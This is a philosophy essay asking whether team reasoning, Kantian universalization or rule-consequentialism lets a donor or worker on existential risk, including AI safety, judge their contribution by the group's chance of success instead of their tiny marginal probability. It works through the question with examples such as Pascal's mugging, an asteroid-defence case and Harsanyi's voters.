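# Team reasoning and group agency as grounds for judging existential risk work by the group's chance of success

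## Whose chance of success counts: the individual's or the group's

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. One person who works or gives money to reduce such a risk is very unlikely to determine whether the catastrophe happens, but many such people together may have a fair chance of preventing it. Either of two ideas from philosophy and economics might allow a person to judge this work by the group's chance of success instead of their own. In team reasoning, a person works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does their part in it. On theories of group agency, some organized groups, such as governments and foundations, are agents with their own aims and decisions.

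The usual case for existential risk work relies on expected value and makes no reference to groups. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the act to choose is the one with the highest expected value. Since the future could hold an enormous number of people, even a very small cut in the risk of extinction has a high expected value. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives 10^14 future lives as its most cautious estimate. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

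Many people accept this kind of calculation at ordinary odds but distrust it at extreme ones. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Fanaticism, as Barrett defines it in *In Defence of Moderation*, is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some prize large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure benefit.

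The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You are almost sure he is lying, but it is hard to defend a probability of exactly zero that he is telling the truth. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that on the Bayesian view of evidence, a person who starts at zero stays there even if they are later shown the Seventh Dimension. Once the probability is above zero, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying has positive expected value. Kosonen also retells a version, due to Balfour, in which the mugger has read about existential risk. A man in a pub says that a secretive organization is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable, and that the brewery behind a certain ale is developing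 the vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. He has left his wallet at home, so he argues that buying him a pint might save humanity.

One way to refuse the pint is probability discounting, the view that decision-makers should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed it. Its defenders disagree widely about the threshold, and Kosonen collects three of their answers. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by comparing the daily risk of death at 47 with the risk at 37. More recently, Monton treats fifty tails in a row as something that will not happen, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the number is subjective within reason.

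Discounting tiny probabilities has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It is reckless, requiring one to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain; or it is timid, allowing one to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or it makes "better than" non-transitive. Still, Greaves and MacAskill count resistance to fanaticism among the most plausible ways their own argument could fail. The reply to it depends a good deal on which probability is supposed to be tiny.

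### Three probabilities

People who work on AI safety are sometimes accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging, and some reply that they can't have because an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to show that this reply fails. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that the stranger can do this is one in a bajillion, but the stranger reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one because the probability of hell is 50%. Yet the chance that handing over your wallet would change the outcome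 is still at most one in a bajillion.

That reply is not a good reason to hand over a wallet, because the 50% is the probability that the bad outcome happens if you do nothing, and it doesn't measure whether paying would help. Thornley then says that the chance of helping is high enough for AI, because the situation is still open and most readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI laboratory. That may be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and Thornley gives no figure for the chance.

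In the discussion under Thornley's post, one commenter said that people who cite the high risk are usually arguing about what society should do, and assume that society could do something. Another accepted this for governments but thought that, for a single person, the step from "doom is likely" to "you can avert it" was "way too doubtful to leave implicit". A third changed the story so that a bajillion payments, taken together, were certain to fix the coin, and argued that the fear of being mugged is misguided if it stops all those payments and everyone ends up in hell. But this commenter also granted that humanity assigning one more person's worth of effort to a problem differs somewhat from one person deciding to work on it.

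The question involves three distinct probabilities. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more to prevent it. The collective success probability is the probability that a group's combined efforts avert it. The marginal probability is the amount by which one person's act changes the probability of success, given what everyone else does. Neither of the last two can exceed the baseline risk, and both can be low even when it is high. People can easily overstate the collective success probability by confusing it with the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, there is a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe even if the group does nothing.

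### What $10,000 and $1 billion buy

The standard numbers for AI come from Greaves and MacAskill. They assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. An individual who gives $10,000 contributes a hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion and so, in proportion, lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen uses the same figures, with a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000, a collective success probability of 1 in 100,000 and a marginal probability of 1 in 10 billion.

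Both inputs are estimates, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. They meant the figures to be conservative. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers they cite was 5%, and using 5% instead of 0.1% would raise both results fifty-fold. They call the scaling from $1 billion to $10,000 "naive" but approximately correct. It would overstate what a small donation achieves if returns increased with scale, so that the first few thousand dollars did almost nothing. They think diminishing returns are much more likely, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a gift does harm.

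If returns are linear, someone who maximizes expected value will value each dollar equally whether they consider spending $1 billion or $10,000. A 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk for $1 billion and a 1 in 10 billion reduction for $10,000 both come to 1 in 100 trillion per dollar, and the future at stake is the same in both cases.

A discounter gets a different result. Kosonen compares the $10,000 gift to AI safety with a gift of the same size to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives in expectation. Even with only 10^14 future lives at stake, the AI gift has an expected value of 10,000 lives. Treat 1 in 10 billion as zero and the 10,000 drops to nothing, so malaria wins. Whether the larger sum survives depends on the threshold:

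| Threshold | $10,000 (1 in 10 billion) | $1 billion (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | ignored | ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | ignored | counts |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | counts | counts |

Judging the billion-dollar group instead of the individual donor changes the verdict only for thresholds between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000, such as Condorcet's. Monton's threshold is lower, so he has no reason to ignore even the single gift to AI safety. He would still ignore $10,000 for asteroid detection, which Kosonen gives a 1 in 33,000 trillion chance of success. Buffon's threshold is higher, so a follower of his would need a group with at least $10 billion, and more if returns diminish.

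Whether a discounter can ignore the gift also depends on whether they apply the threshold to outcomes or to states of the world. On these figures, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, which is well above all three thresholds, so someone who ignores only improbable outcomes has no grounds for ignoring the gift. Kosonen explains that a discounter who wants to ignore it has to sort the possibilities by what the gift does. In one state, the catastrophe happens whether or not you give. In another, your gift decides whether it happens, and in the third, humanity is safe either way. The state in which your gift is decisive has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so someone who discounts improbable states ignores it.

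Greaves and MacAskill themselves conclude that the probabilities may be problematically small for the individual but not for society. For society, they compare the 1 in 100,000 with everyday precautions. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks a driver fanatical for wearing a seat belt. For the single donor, they found hardly any ordinary decision that depends on odds of one in 10 billion. The nearest was wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubted that this is why people buckle up. (Their text has "$10 billion" at this point, but the arithmetic only works with $1 billion.) They are inclined to trust the intuition about society. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why a donor who holds $10,000 should decide by what $1 billion would do.

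Like discounting, risk aversion is a departure from expected value for which the perspective matters. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) study people who care about the difference they themselves make and are risk-averse about it. Such a person prefers a dependable small contribution to a long shot. If everyone in a population has that preference, the overall result can be worse for the world than one they could have achieved.

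### The Asteroid case

In Kosonen's main example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless something stops it. There are many defence stations, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. Firing costs a little, and if enough stations fire, one of them will probably succeed. Kosonen gives no numbers, but suppose there are 10,000 stations, each shot has an independent 0.03% chance of stopping the asteroid, and the asteroid is certain to hit if every shot misses. Suppose also that every crew ignores probabilities below 0.1%.

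A single shot misses with probability 0.9997. All 10,000 miss with probability 0.9997^10,000, which is about 0.05. So if every station fires, the Earth survives about 95% of the time. What one station adds depends on how many others are firing. If k others fire, it makes the difference only when all k of them miss and its own shot hits, which has probability 0.9997^k × 0.0003:

| Other stations firing | Chance of success without this one | What this one adds (percentage points) |
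|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 78% | 0.0067 |
| 9,999 | 95% | 0.0015 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is below 0.1. Whatever a crew that discounts believes about the others, it will therefore stand down to save itself the cost of firing. All 10,000 crews do so and the asteroid hits, and Kosonen uses this result to argue against discounting. Yet even a small group can clear the threshold, since four stations together have a 0.12% chance.

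A crew that maximizes expected value does not have this problem. Even in the last row, 0.0015% of eight billion lives is about 120,000 lives, so firing is worth almost any sacrifice a crew could make. The crew only needs to consider what the others are likely to do, not the group's 95%.

Dividing the group's chance of success equally among its members overstates what each one adds when all the others act. Each station's equal share is 95% / 10,000, or about 0.0095%, more than six times what the last station adds when all the others fire. The two figures differ because one hit is enough, but 10,000 shots at 0.03% each produce three hits on average. In about 15% of cases exactly one shot hits, and that station's decision to fire made the difference between survival and collision. In about 80% of cases two or more hit, and the Earth would have survived without any one of them. A station's marginal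 probability is therefore the 15% divided by 10,000, or 0.0015%, while the equal share divides the whole 95%. If the stations join one after another, the first adds 0.03 percentage points, each later one adds a little less, and the average is 0.0095.

This gap doesn't appear in the donation figures because the assumption of linear returns makes the last dollar as effective as the average dollar. With diminishing returns, the last dollar achieves less than the average, so a late donor who claims an equal share of the total overstates their own contribution.

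The 95% also depends on each station's success being independent of the others'. If all 10,000 stations fired the same model of missile, and that model had a 0.03% chance of working at all, the group's chance would be 0.03%, the same as one station's, even if a working missile never missed. Adding people to an effort raises its chance of success only to the extent that they don't all fail for the same reason.

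A crew also cannot use 95% in its own expected-value calculation. If all 10,000 crews did that, they would together take credit for about 9,500 rescues of one planet. A more careful argument pairs the group's chance with the group's costs. On this argument, a 95% chance of saving the Earth is clearly worth 10,000 shots, so each crew should fire its own. The premise is hard to dispute. The difficulty is in the conclusion, because each crew controls only one launcher, which changes the probability of survival by at most 0.03 percentage points. Does any account of acting together justify an individual in using the group's probability instead of the marginal one?

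## Kant's universal law and the duty to do one's share

Immanuel Kant's ethics is the oldest account that might answer this, and it gives people a reason to join a common effort that doesn't depend on either probability. *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) sets out a principle now called the Formula of Universal Law. It says that you may act on a maxim, a personal rule of action, only if you could also will it as a law for everyone. Kant also puts this as a requirement to act as if your maxim were about to become a law of nature through your will. To apply the principle, you imagine a world where everyone in your position acts on the maxim, and you check whether you can want that world while still acting on the maxim yourself. This test is called universalization.

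In Kant's view, a maxim can fail in two ways. A contradiction in conception arises when one cannot think of the maxim as a universal law without inconsistency. Kant's example is a man in need who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything. A contradiction in the will arises when the universal law is conceivable but no rational person could want it. Here Kant imagines a comfortable man who decides never to help people in hardship. Humanity could survive under that law, but the man would have to will a world in which nobody helps him when he needs it.

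Contradictions in conception correspond to perfect duties, which allow no exceptions to suit one's inclinations, while contradictions in the will correspond to imperfect duties, which leave more room for choice. Kant also thinks that people who break a duty do not, and cannot, will that everyone do the same. They want the rule to stay in force but make an exception for themselves, much as a free rider does.

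John Stuart Mill objected that Kant fails to show any contradiction in everyone adopting an immoral maxim, and shows only that nobody would like the consequences. That would make Kant a rule-consequentialist, someone who judges rules by their results. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) defends a "practical contradiction" interpretation that avoids this. On her reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. For example, a false promise made to get cash would no longer work if everyone made false promises to get cash.

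Korsgaard prefers this reading to a purely logical one because of cases like a parent who gets to sleep by killing babies that cry at night. Everyone could do that without anything becoming inconceivable. To rule out some violent acts, she argues that wanting a thing includes wanting to be secure in having it, and universal violence would remove that security. She explains contradictions in the will similarly, but there the frustrated purpose is one that anyone with a will must have, such as being able to pursue their ends effectively.

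### Leaving catastrophe to others

Someone might act on the maxim "I will leave preventing catastrophe to others whenever my own chance of making the difference is tiny, so that I can keep my time and money for my own projects." The maxim states its purpose because Korsgaard would want it included. In the Asteroid case every crew's chance is tiny, so if all of them act on this maxim, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

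That involves no logical contradiction, since a world where everyone leaves a job to everyone else is easy to imagine, but it does involve a practical one. A crew that stands down to save the resources firing would use wants to enjoy what it saves, and it can't if it is dead. Korsgaard argues similarly about a man who murders a rival to get a job, saying that his purpose includes staying alive because he can't hold the job otherwise. So on her reading the maxim fails in conception, and the duty to fire looks like a perfect one.

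The result is less clear when the catastrophe is a century away. Someone who saves money today and dies before the disaster has achieved their purpose and won't need anybody's help afterwards. A Kantian could reply that a law of nature holds at all times, so the agent would have to will a world in which earlier generations also left every catastrophe to someone else, which would have put the agent at risk. This seems a good reply, but the law now threatens the agent's ability to pursue any ends at all, which suggests a contradiction in the will and an imperfect duty.

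The universal law test is harder to apply when the baseline risk is low. Kosonen's asteroid is almost certain to hit, but the cautious figure for an AI catastrophe was 0.1% over a century. If everyone neglected a risk that small, the people who held back would almost certainly get what they wanted. Kant's examples don't settle how likely universal neglect must be to frustrate people's aims before the maxim fails the test. Korsgaard's point about security helps more if the risk is 5% than if it is 0.1%. The test therefore depends on the baseline risk and on the assumption that a joint effort could lower it, but not on how likely that effort is to succeed.

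The word "whenever" also matters. Suppose each shot had a 1% chance of stopping the asteroid, and the crews decided one after another, each firing only if its shot would add at least 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. The first 230 crews would fire and the rest would not, and the Earth would survive about 90% of the time. The maxim does little harm in this case even if everyone follows it, and is disastrous only where every person's chance is tiny no matter what the others do.

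### Free riding and playing tennis

Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, applies Korsgaard's test to a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean a polluted lake. One of them reasons that either enough others will clean it or too many won't, so a day's work would be wasted either way. Wieland grants that no single person's work decides whether the fish survive. The fisher's maxim still fails the test, because the fisher cares more about the lake than about a day off, and if everyone reasoned this way there would be no fish and no job. In *Cooperation* (2024), Wieland adds that even people who don't care about the collective goal have to cooperate for the sake of others.

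But many innocent plans also depend on other people acting differently. Wieland discusses T. M. Scanlon's example of someone who plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid waiting for a court. If everyone did this, the courts would be packed, so the plan fails the test, yet nobody thinks it is wrong. Allen Wood concludes that the test can't separate free riding from harmless coordination without a separate principle about who owes what. The objection matters here because the division of labour between good causes resembles the tennis case. A doctor who works on malaria because other people are watching for asteroids is also relying on others to do something different.

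The natural fix is to narrow the maxim to "I will leave preventing catastrophe to others when enough others are already doing it." If everyone followed this rule, enough people would do the work, so the maxim would pass. Wieland thinks the fishers' version passes too easily, because the idle fisher still benefits from work the others would rather not do. He proposes that people should make their conduct depend on what others prefer. The tennis player passes if they would stay at home when too many others wanted the court. A fisher may leave cleaning the lake to people who enjoy it, but not to people who do it out of duty and would prefer a free weekend.

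Applied to catastrophes, this proposal would let you leave the research to people who find it more interesting than anything else they could do, provided there are enough of them, but not leave the funding to reluctant donors. Wieland raises the difficulty of a husband who leaves the childcare to a self-sacrificing wife "because she prefers it", and replies that the husband has to find out what she really prefers. Wieland doesn't give an exact account of real preferences, and it would be very hard to apply one to thousands of strangers.

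Philosophers also have not agreed on how narrow a maxim may be. One rule that Wieland examines keeps a detail only if the agent would act differently without it. That removes irrelevant facts such as the day of the week, but it keeps "when my chance is tiny", because the person in question would act if the chance were large. Wieland points out that the rule would also keep a slaveholder's "when nobody can enslave me", and with that condition the slaveholder's maxim passes the universal law test.

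A narrower version of the maxim comes closest to the donor in Kosonen's example: "To save lives, I will give to malaria whenever my chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny." If everyone did this and the catastrophe came, it would kill the people the malaria nets had saved, so the maxim may still involve a practical contradiction. But this donor keeps nothing for themselves and might even be content for everyone to ignore tiny probabilities. Korsgaard says the theory works best against selfishness and advantage-taking, and it is doubtful that discounting tiny probabilities is either.

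### How much an imperfect duty requires

If the duty to do one's share is imperfect, what it requires depends on how much latitude Kant allows in fulfilling it. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that ethics can command the maxim of an action but not the action itself. The law therefore cannot specify how one should act, or how much one should do, towards an end that is also a duty, such as the happiness of others. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that duties of this kind are first of all duties to have certain ends, and only secondarily duties to do particular things.

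Kant's latitude lets people limit one maxim of duty only by another, as when love of one's parents limits what one does for one's neighbours. It does not let them make exceptions whenever they feel like it. Kant holds that a person has to give up part of their welfare without hope of return, but that a maxim of sacrificing one's own true needs for others would contradict itself as a universal law. Individuals have to judge for themselves how much to give between indifference and self-sacrifice.

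On this account, someone who didn't care at all whether humanity survived would violate a duty, but someone who cared and gave $10,000 to fight malaria and nothing to prevent catastrophes probably wouldn't. The duty is therefore quite a weak basis for existential risk work in particular. A Kantian could try to strengthen it by testing how people use their latitude. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* argues that the shape of these duties depends at least partly on applying the universal law to maxims, and "I will always choose some other cause" looks like it could fail. But "I will always choose catastrophe prevention" fails too, since nobody would be left to treat malaria. Both maxims need the condition that enough other people are willing to do the rest.

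In *Kantian Climate Justice*, Breitenbach draws a related conclusion about emissions, that individuals have obligations that can be specified only by reference to the collective they belong to. Such an obligation can be surprisingly light. Suppose that only $1 billion in total could usefully be spent on AI safety, and that the world's richest billion people ought to pay for it. Each person's fair share would be $1. A person who maximizes expected value and sees that hardly anyone gives might give thousands of dollars before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. A Kantian who thinks people owe only their fair share can stop at $1. Kant's duty of beneficence might require more, but it doesn't specify how much.

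### Collective harm

Modern Kantians have mostly worked out these ideas for harms like climate change, where many people together cause the damage and no single act seems to matter. The causal inefficacy problem is to explain what reason a person has to act in such cases. Derek Parfit thought that Kant's theory needed substantial revision to deal with it, but Albertzart argues that imperfect duties are enough. Wieland contrasts her view with his own by saying that he objects to leaving your own problems for others to solve, while she objects to leaving other people's problems for others to solve. Her version is more useful for catastrophes that would strike after our deaths. *A Kantian Justification of Fair Shares Climate Ethics and Imperfect Duties* (2026) likewise argues that looking at the agent's will avoids doubts about whether single acts affect the climate.

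I don't think this removes all the doubts. A person who has adopted the happiness of others as an end will look for effective ways to promote it. If they believe that malaria nets do so and that one more shot at the asteroid doesn't, that end seems to favor the nets. To resist this, a Kantian has to say that doing one's part matters for some reason besides promoting that end, and fairness to the other contributors is the obvious candidate.

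Budolfson is more sceptical in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*. Deontology is the family of theories, including Kant's, on which duties don't depend only on consequences. Budolfson assumes for the sake of argument that a single purchase can't be expected to affect how much harm a supply chain does. He then describes a conscientious Kantian shopper who resolves to respect others, harm no one, support just institutions and better regulation, and pursue their own projects within those limits. He argues that everyone could act on this maxim, and that it allows the shopper to buy a product with a harmful supply chain.

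The argument works less well for existential risk. The shopper's maxim already includes support for regulation and social progress, and one person's support for a regulation rarely decides whether it passes. So the ideal Kantian in Budolfson's example does their part in collective efforts that would probably turn out the same without them. Working to prevent a catastrophe is much more like supporting the regulation than declining to buy the product.

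Budolfson directs two further cases at universalizing theories other than Kant's. In the Stampede Case, everyone would be safe if everyone stopped running, but a person who stops alone will almost certainly be trampled and will help nobody. In the Charity Case, Charity A does more good per dollar on average, but its budget is so large that your gift would make no difference, while a gift to Charity B would go straight to several desperately poor people. Budolfson thinks you should keep running and give to B. Most readers will agree. The Charity Case is uncomfortably close to the choice between a large existential risk fund and malaria nets, except that Budolfson stipulates a marginal effect of exactly zero for the gift to A. I think Korsgaard's test survives the Stampede Case, because running still protects the runner when everyone else runs.

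Budolfson's own solution is that an act is more objectionable the more essential the harm behind it is to the act. He compares two skin creams. Manufacturers can make the first only by killing people, while the suppliers of the second, an ordinary cream, do just as much harm incidentally. His solution may explain why buying the first cream is worse, but it gives no reason to contribute to a rescue, because keeping one's money need not have any harm behind it.

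### Roemer's Kantian optimization

The economist John Roemer turned universalization into a rule for choosing in games. In *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010), he called a set of contributions a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone's contribution to change by the same factor. *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2018) also gives a simpler version for people in the same position, in which each contributes the amount they would like everyone to contribute. Roemer contrasts this with Nash optimization, the standard assumption in game theory, where each player takes the others' contributions as fixed and chooses what is best for themselves.

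Suppose there are 100 people with 10 units each. Each unit given costs the giver 1 and brings 0.05 to every person, including the giver. If one person gives E and the total given is S, that person's payoff is 0.05S − E. A Nash optimizer sees that giving one more unit changes their own payoff by 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, whatever the others do, and gives nothing. A Kantian optimizer sees that if everyone gives one more unit, their own payoff changes by 100 × 0.05 − 1 = +4, and gives all 10. If there are only some Kantians, the results are as follows:

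| Kantians among the 100 | Payoff to each Kantian | Payoff to each Nash optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 | 40 | – |

Roemer's Kantians care about their own payoffs, not other people's, and differ from Nash optimizers only in how they choose. Someone who counted everybody's gains equally would give even without Kantian reasoning, since each unit costs 1 and produces 5 in total. Kantian optimization therefore adds nothing to this example for a donor who already cares about everyone.

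Kantian optimization can change the choice of a donor who discounts tiny probabilities. In the Asteroid case, a crew that discounts them stands down if it considers only its own shot. If it chooses as a Kantian optimizer, it compares a world where all the crews fire, which has a 95% chance of survival, to a world where none do, and so it fires. The collective success probability then guides an individual crew's choice, although the crew need not believe that its own shot has anything close to a 95% chance of success.

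Roemer proves that when everyone's contributions benefit everyone else, the simple Kantian outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This needn't mean that everyone always contributes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, shows that Kantian players who can randomize will sometimes defect in this game if a lone defector gains more than the other player loses, because occasional defection then raises the average payoff.

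The table also shows what is wrong with being the only Kantian. Roemer accepts this and does not claim that choosing this way is rational in a true one-off game. It requires trust that others will do the same, which people get from experience or from their culture. He thinks many people are "conditional Kantians", who recycle, for example, once they see that enough of their neighbours do. This would let a Kantian keep running in Budolfson's stampede, but it also means that the rule gives a lone donor no reason to act when few others are giving. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, propose protecting Kantians from exploitation by applying the test only to contributions above what self-interest would recommend. When such a Kantian meets a Nash optimizer, the self-interested outcome is stable.

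Roemer's rule thus allows a person to use the group's probability only if they can trust the group to act. Kant's own test doesn't use a success probability, so someone who discounts small probabilities can't dismiss the reason it gives by rounding 1 in 10 billion down to zero. For the same reason, the test doesn't entitle a donor to use the group's 1 in 100,000 in their own expected-value calculation, and it provides no way to weigh doing one's fair share of catastrophe prevention against saving 2.5 lives from malaria.

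## Rule-consequentialism and "what if everyone did that?"

Consequentialists have their own form of universalization, which depends on how good the results would be if everyone followed a rule. Since results can be compared, it might provide a way to weigh catastrophe prevention against malaria nets, which Kant's test does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), full rule-consequentialism selects rules solely by the goodness of their consequences, and these rules determine which acts are wrong. Act consequentialism judges each act directly by its consequences. When only people's well-being counts, philosophers call the two views rule utilitarianism and act utilitarianism.

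In *Utilitarianism Revised* (1936), the economist R. F. Harrod explained why a utilitarian should care what would happen if everyone did the same. When people perform some acts on n similar occasions, the consequences are more than n times those of a single act. One lie hardly affects trust, but a million lies may destroy it, which is far more than a million times the harm of one.

Harrod's reason doesn't apply to the donors, because with linear returns 100,000 gifts of $10,000 do exactly 100,000 times as much as one. It applies to the Asteroid case only if we compare the effect of all the shots with that of the last one. Ten thousand times the last shot's 0.0015 percentage points is 15 points, while all the shots together add 95. But if the other 9,999 crews are going to fire, the last crew adds only 0.0015 points.

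In *What would happen if everybody acted like me* (1953), A. C. Ewing asked why the bad effects of everybody lying should stop him from telling a useful lie, when his lie won't make everybody lie. Yet he granted that people do sometimes argue this way. His example is a man who thinks he shouldn't have to pay income tax, because the money makes a big difference to him and no appreciable difference to society. A donor who discounts tiny probabilities reasons similarly about a large existential risk fund, though this donor wants to spend the money on malaria nets rather than keep it.

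In *Generalization in Ethics*, Marcus G. Singer (1961) argues that if the consequences of everyone acting in a certain way would be undesirable, then nobody ought to act in that way without a special justification. He held that this argument fails in cases he called invertible, where the consequences would be undesirable both if everyone acted that way and if no one did. For example, if everyone grew food, people would lack everything else, and if no one did, they would starve. "Work on existential risk" is invertible too, since there would be no farmers or doctors if everyone did it full-time. Singer's argument can therefore support only a more specific rule about how many people should do the work or in what circumstances.

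### Harsanyi's thousand voters

The economist John Harsanyi made the contrast between act and rule utilitarians precise. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behavior as given and chooses the best act. A rule utilitarian chooses one strategy for all rule utilitarians and takes as given only the behavior of people who aren't rule utilitarians.

In a 1980 example, Harsanyi imagines 1,000 voters who all favor a very desirable measure, which passes only if every one of them votes. Voting is slightly inconvenient, and the voters can't communicate. Harsanyi argues that an act utilitarian will vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 will, so a single doubter can defeat the measure. Rule utilitarians choose between everyone voting and nobody voting, so they all vote.

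The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* (2014) shows that "reasonably sure" is much too strong. Suppose voting reduces each voter's well-being by 1 unit and the measure is worth 2,000 units in total. If the other 999 all vote, one more vote brings a net gain of 1,999 units, and otherwise it wastes 1. An act utilitarian should therefore vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that all the others will.

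Even that can be hard to reach. If the voters decide independently, each must be at least 99.24% likely to vote for the chance that 999 do so to reach 1 in 2,000. An act utilitarian who expects 99% turnout should stay at home. So act utilitarians all vote if they are confident in each other and all stay at home if they aren't, and either way each person is right about their own vote. The post tentatively favors requiring ideal act utilitarians to settle on the better pattern, but acknowledges that standard decision theory doesn't require it.

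Rule utilitarians can also go wrong if they ignore human error. Suppose that each person who sets out to vote has a 99.5% chance of getting there. If all 1,000 try, they all succeed only about 0.67% of the time, so on average they gain about 13 units and lose 995. The best rule is for everyone to stay at home. Yet if the other 999 are going to try, one more attempt also gains about 13 units and loses only 1, so people who consider their votes one at a time vote too much here.

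In the unanimous vote, unlike the Asteroid case, everyone's attempt is necessary for success. If all the others try, one person's attempt raises the chance of success from zero to 0.67%, so the marginal probability equals the collective success probability. Some existential risk work may be like this. If a thousand laboratories stored a virus that could end humanity, and one leak were enough, each laboratory's precautions would matter a great deal once the others were secure. A discounter in such a laboratory wouldn't need to appeal to the group to justify those precautions.

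The group's chance of success differs from one member's chance of making a difference in another of Harsanyi's examples, where 1,000 supporters face 800 opponents and a simple majority wins. One supporter's vote matters only if exactly 800 other supporters vote. If all 1,000 vote, the measure is certain to pass and would have passed without any one of them. Rule utilitarians still all vote if they have to choose between everyone voting and no one voting. If they can randomize, they can do better by each voting with a probability of 85%. About 150 people would then avoid the inconvenience, and the measure would have only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of failing. A rule of this kind also avoids Singer's problem with invertible cases, because it can direct a share of the population to a task without naming anyone.

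### Lyons and the rule "where your help is still needed"

In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism*, David Lyons (1965) argued that the two kinds of utilitarianism give the same verdicts once acts are fully described. What an act achieves depends partly on what others are doing, so a full description includes what they do. The act to generalize is therefore "voting when exactly 800 other supporters vote", which always decides the result. If an act does good in its exact circumstances, it also does good whenever anyone else does it in those circumstances. The argument also works for rules. If a rule sometimes required a worse act, people could improve it by adding "except where something else would do more good", and after enough exceptions only act utilitarianism would be left.

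If everyone followed the rule "Work on existential risk", far too many people would do the work. "Work on existential risk where your help is still needed" is better, because the surplus workers would go back to farms and hospitals. But to know whether their help is still needed, people have to estimate what they would add given what everyone else is doing, which is the marginal probability. The improved rule thus amounts to the act consequentialist's advice. It doesn't help a discounter, who will take "needed" to mean "having more than a tiny chance of making the difference". In the Asteroid case, all the crews would then stand down.

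A rule can avoid this by defining need in terms of a total, as in "give until the fund reaches $1 billion". Whoever sets the total has to consider the group's chance of success, but each donor only has to check whether the fund has reached the total. Lyons would presumably reply that the exact circumstances still matter, and that the rule should make an exception for a donor who could do more good elsewhere.

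Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, gives two reasons why the collapse argument fails. One, which he credits to Gibbard and Regan, is that everyone can satisfy act consequentialism without producing the best result, as when all of Harsanyi's voters stay at home because the others do. Regan built an alternative theory to close this gap. The other is that the argument covers only worlds where everyone complies. It shows that people who all follow the best rule also do what act consequentialism requires, but it doesn't show this for one person who follows the rule when others don't.

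In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), Harsanyi also rejected the equivalence, mainly because people adjust to the rules they expect others to follow. If everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever doing so did slightly more good, they would stop relying on promises. Act utilitarians can count only the small loss of trust that one broken promise causes, but rule utilitarians can count what people lose when they all know that the rule permits breaking promises in such cases.

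### Partial compliance

Harsanyi's point about trust makes the difference between complying with a rule and accepting it important. People comply with a rule if they act as it requires and accept it if they have internalized it, and they can do either without the other. If everyone complied with "work where your help is still needed", the work would by definition go to the right people, but if everyone merely accepted it, many would misjudge the need, probably more often in favor of the career they already wanted. The rule would also be harder to teach than one that requires people to give a fixed share of their income.

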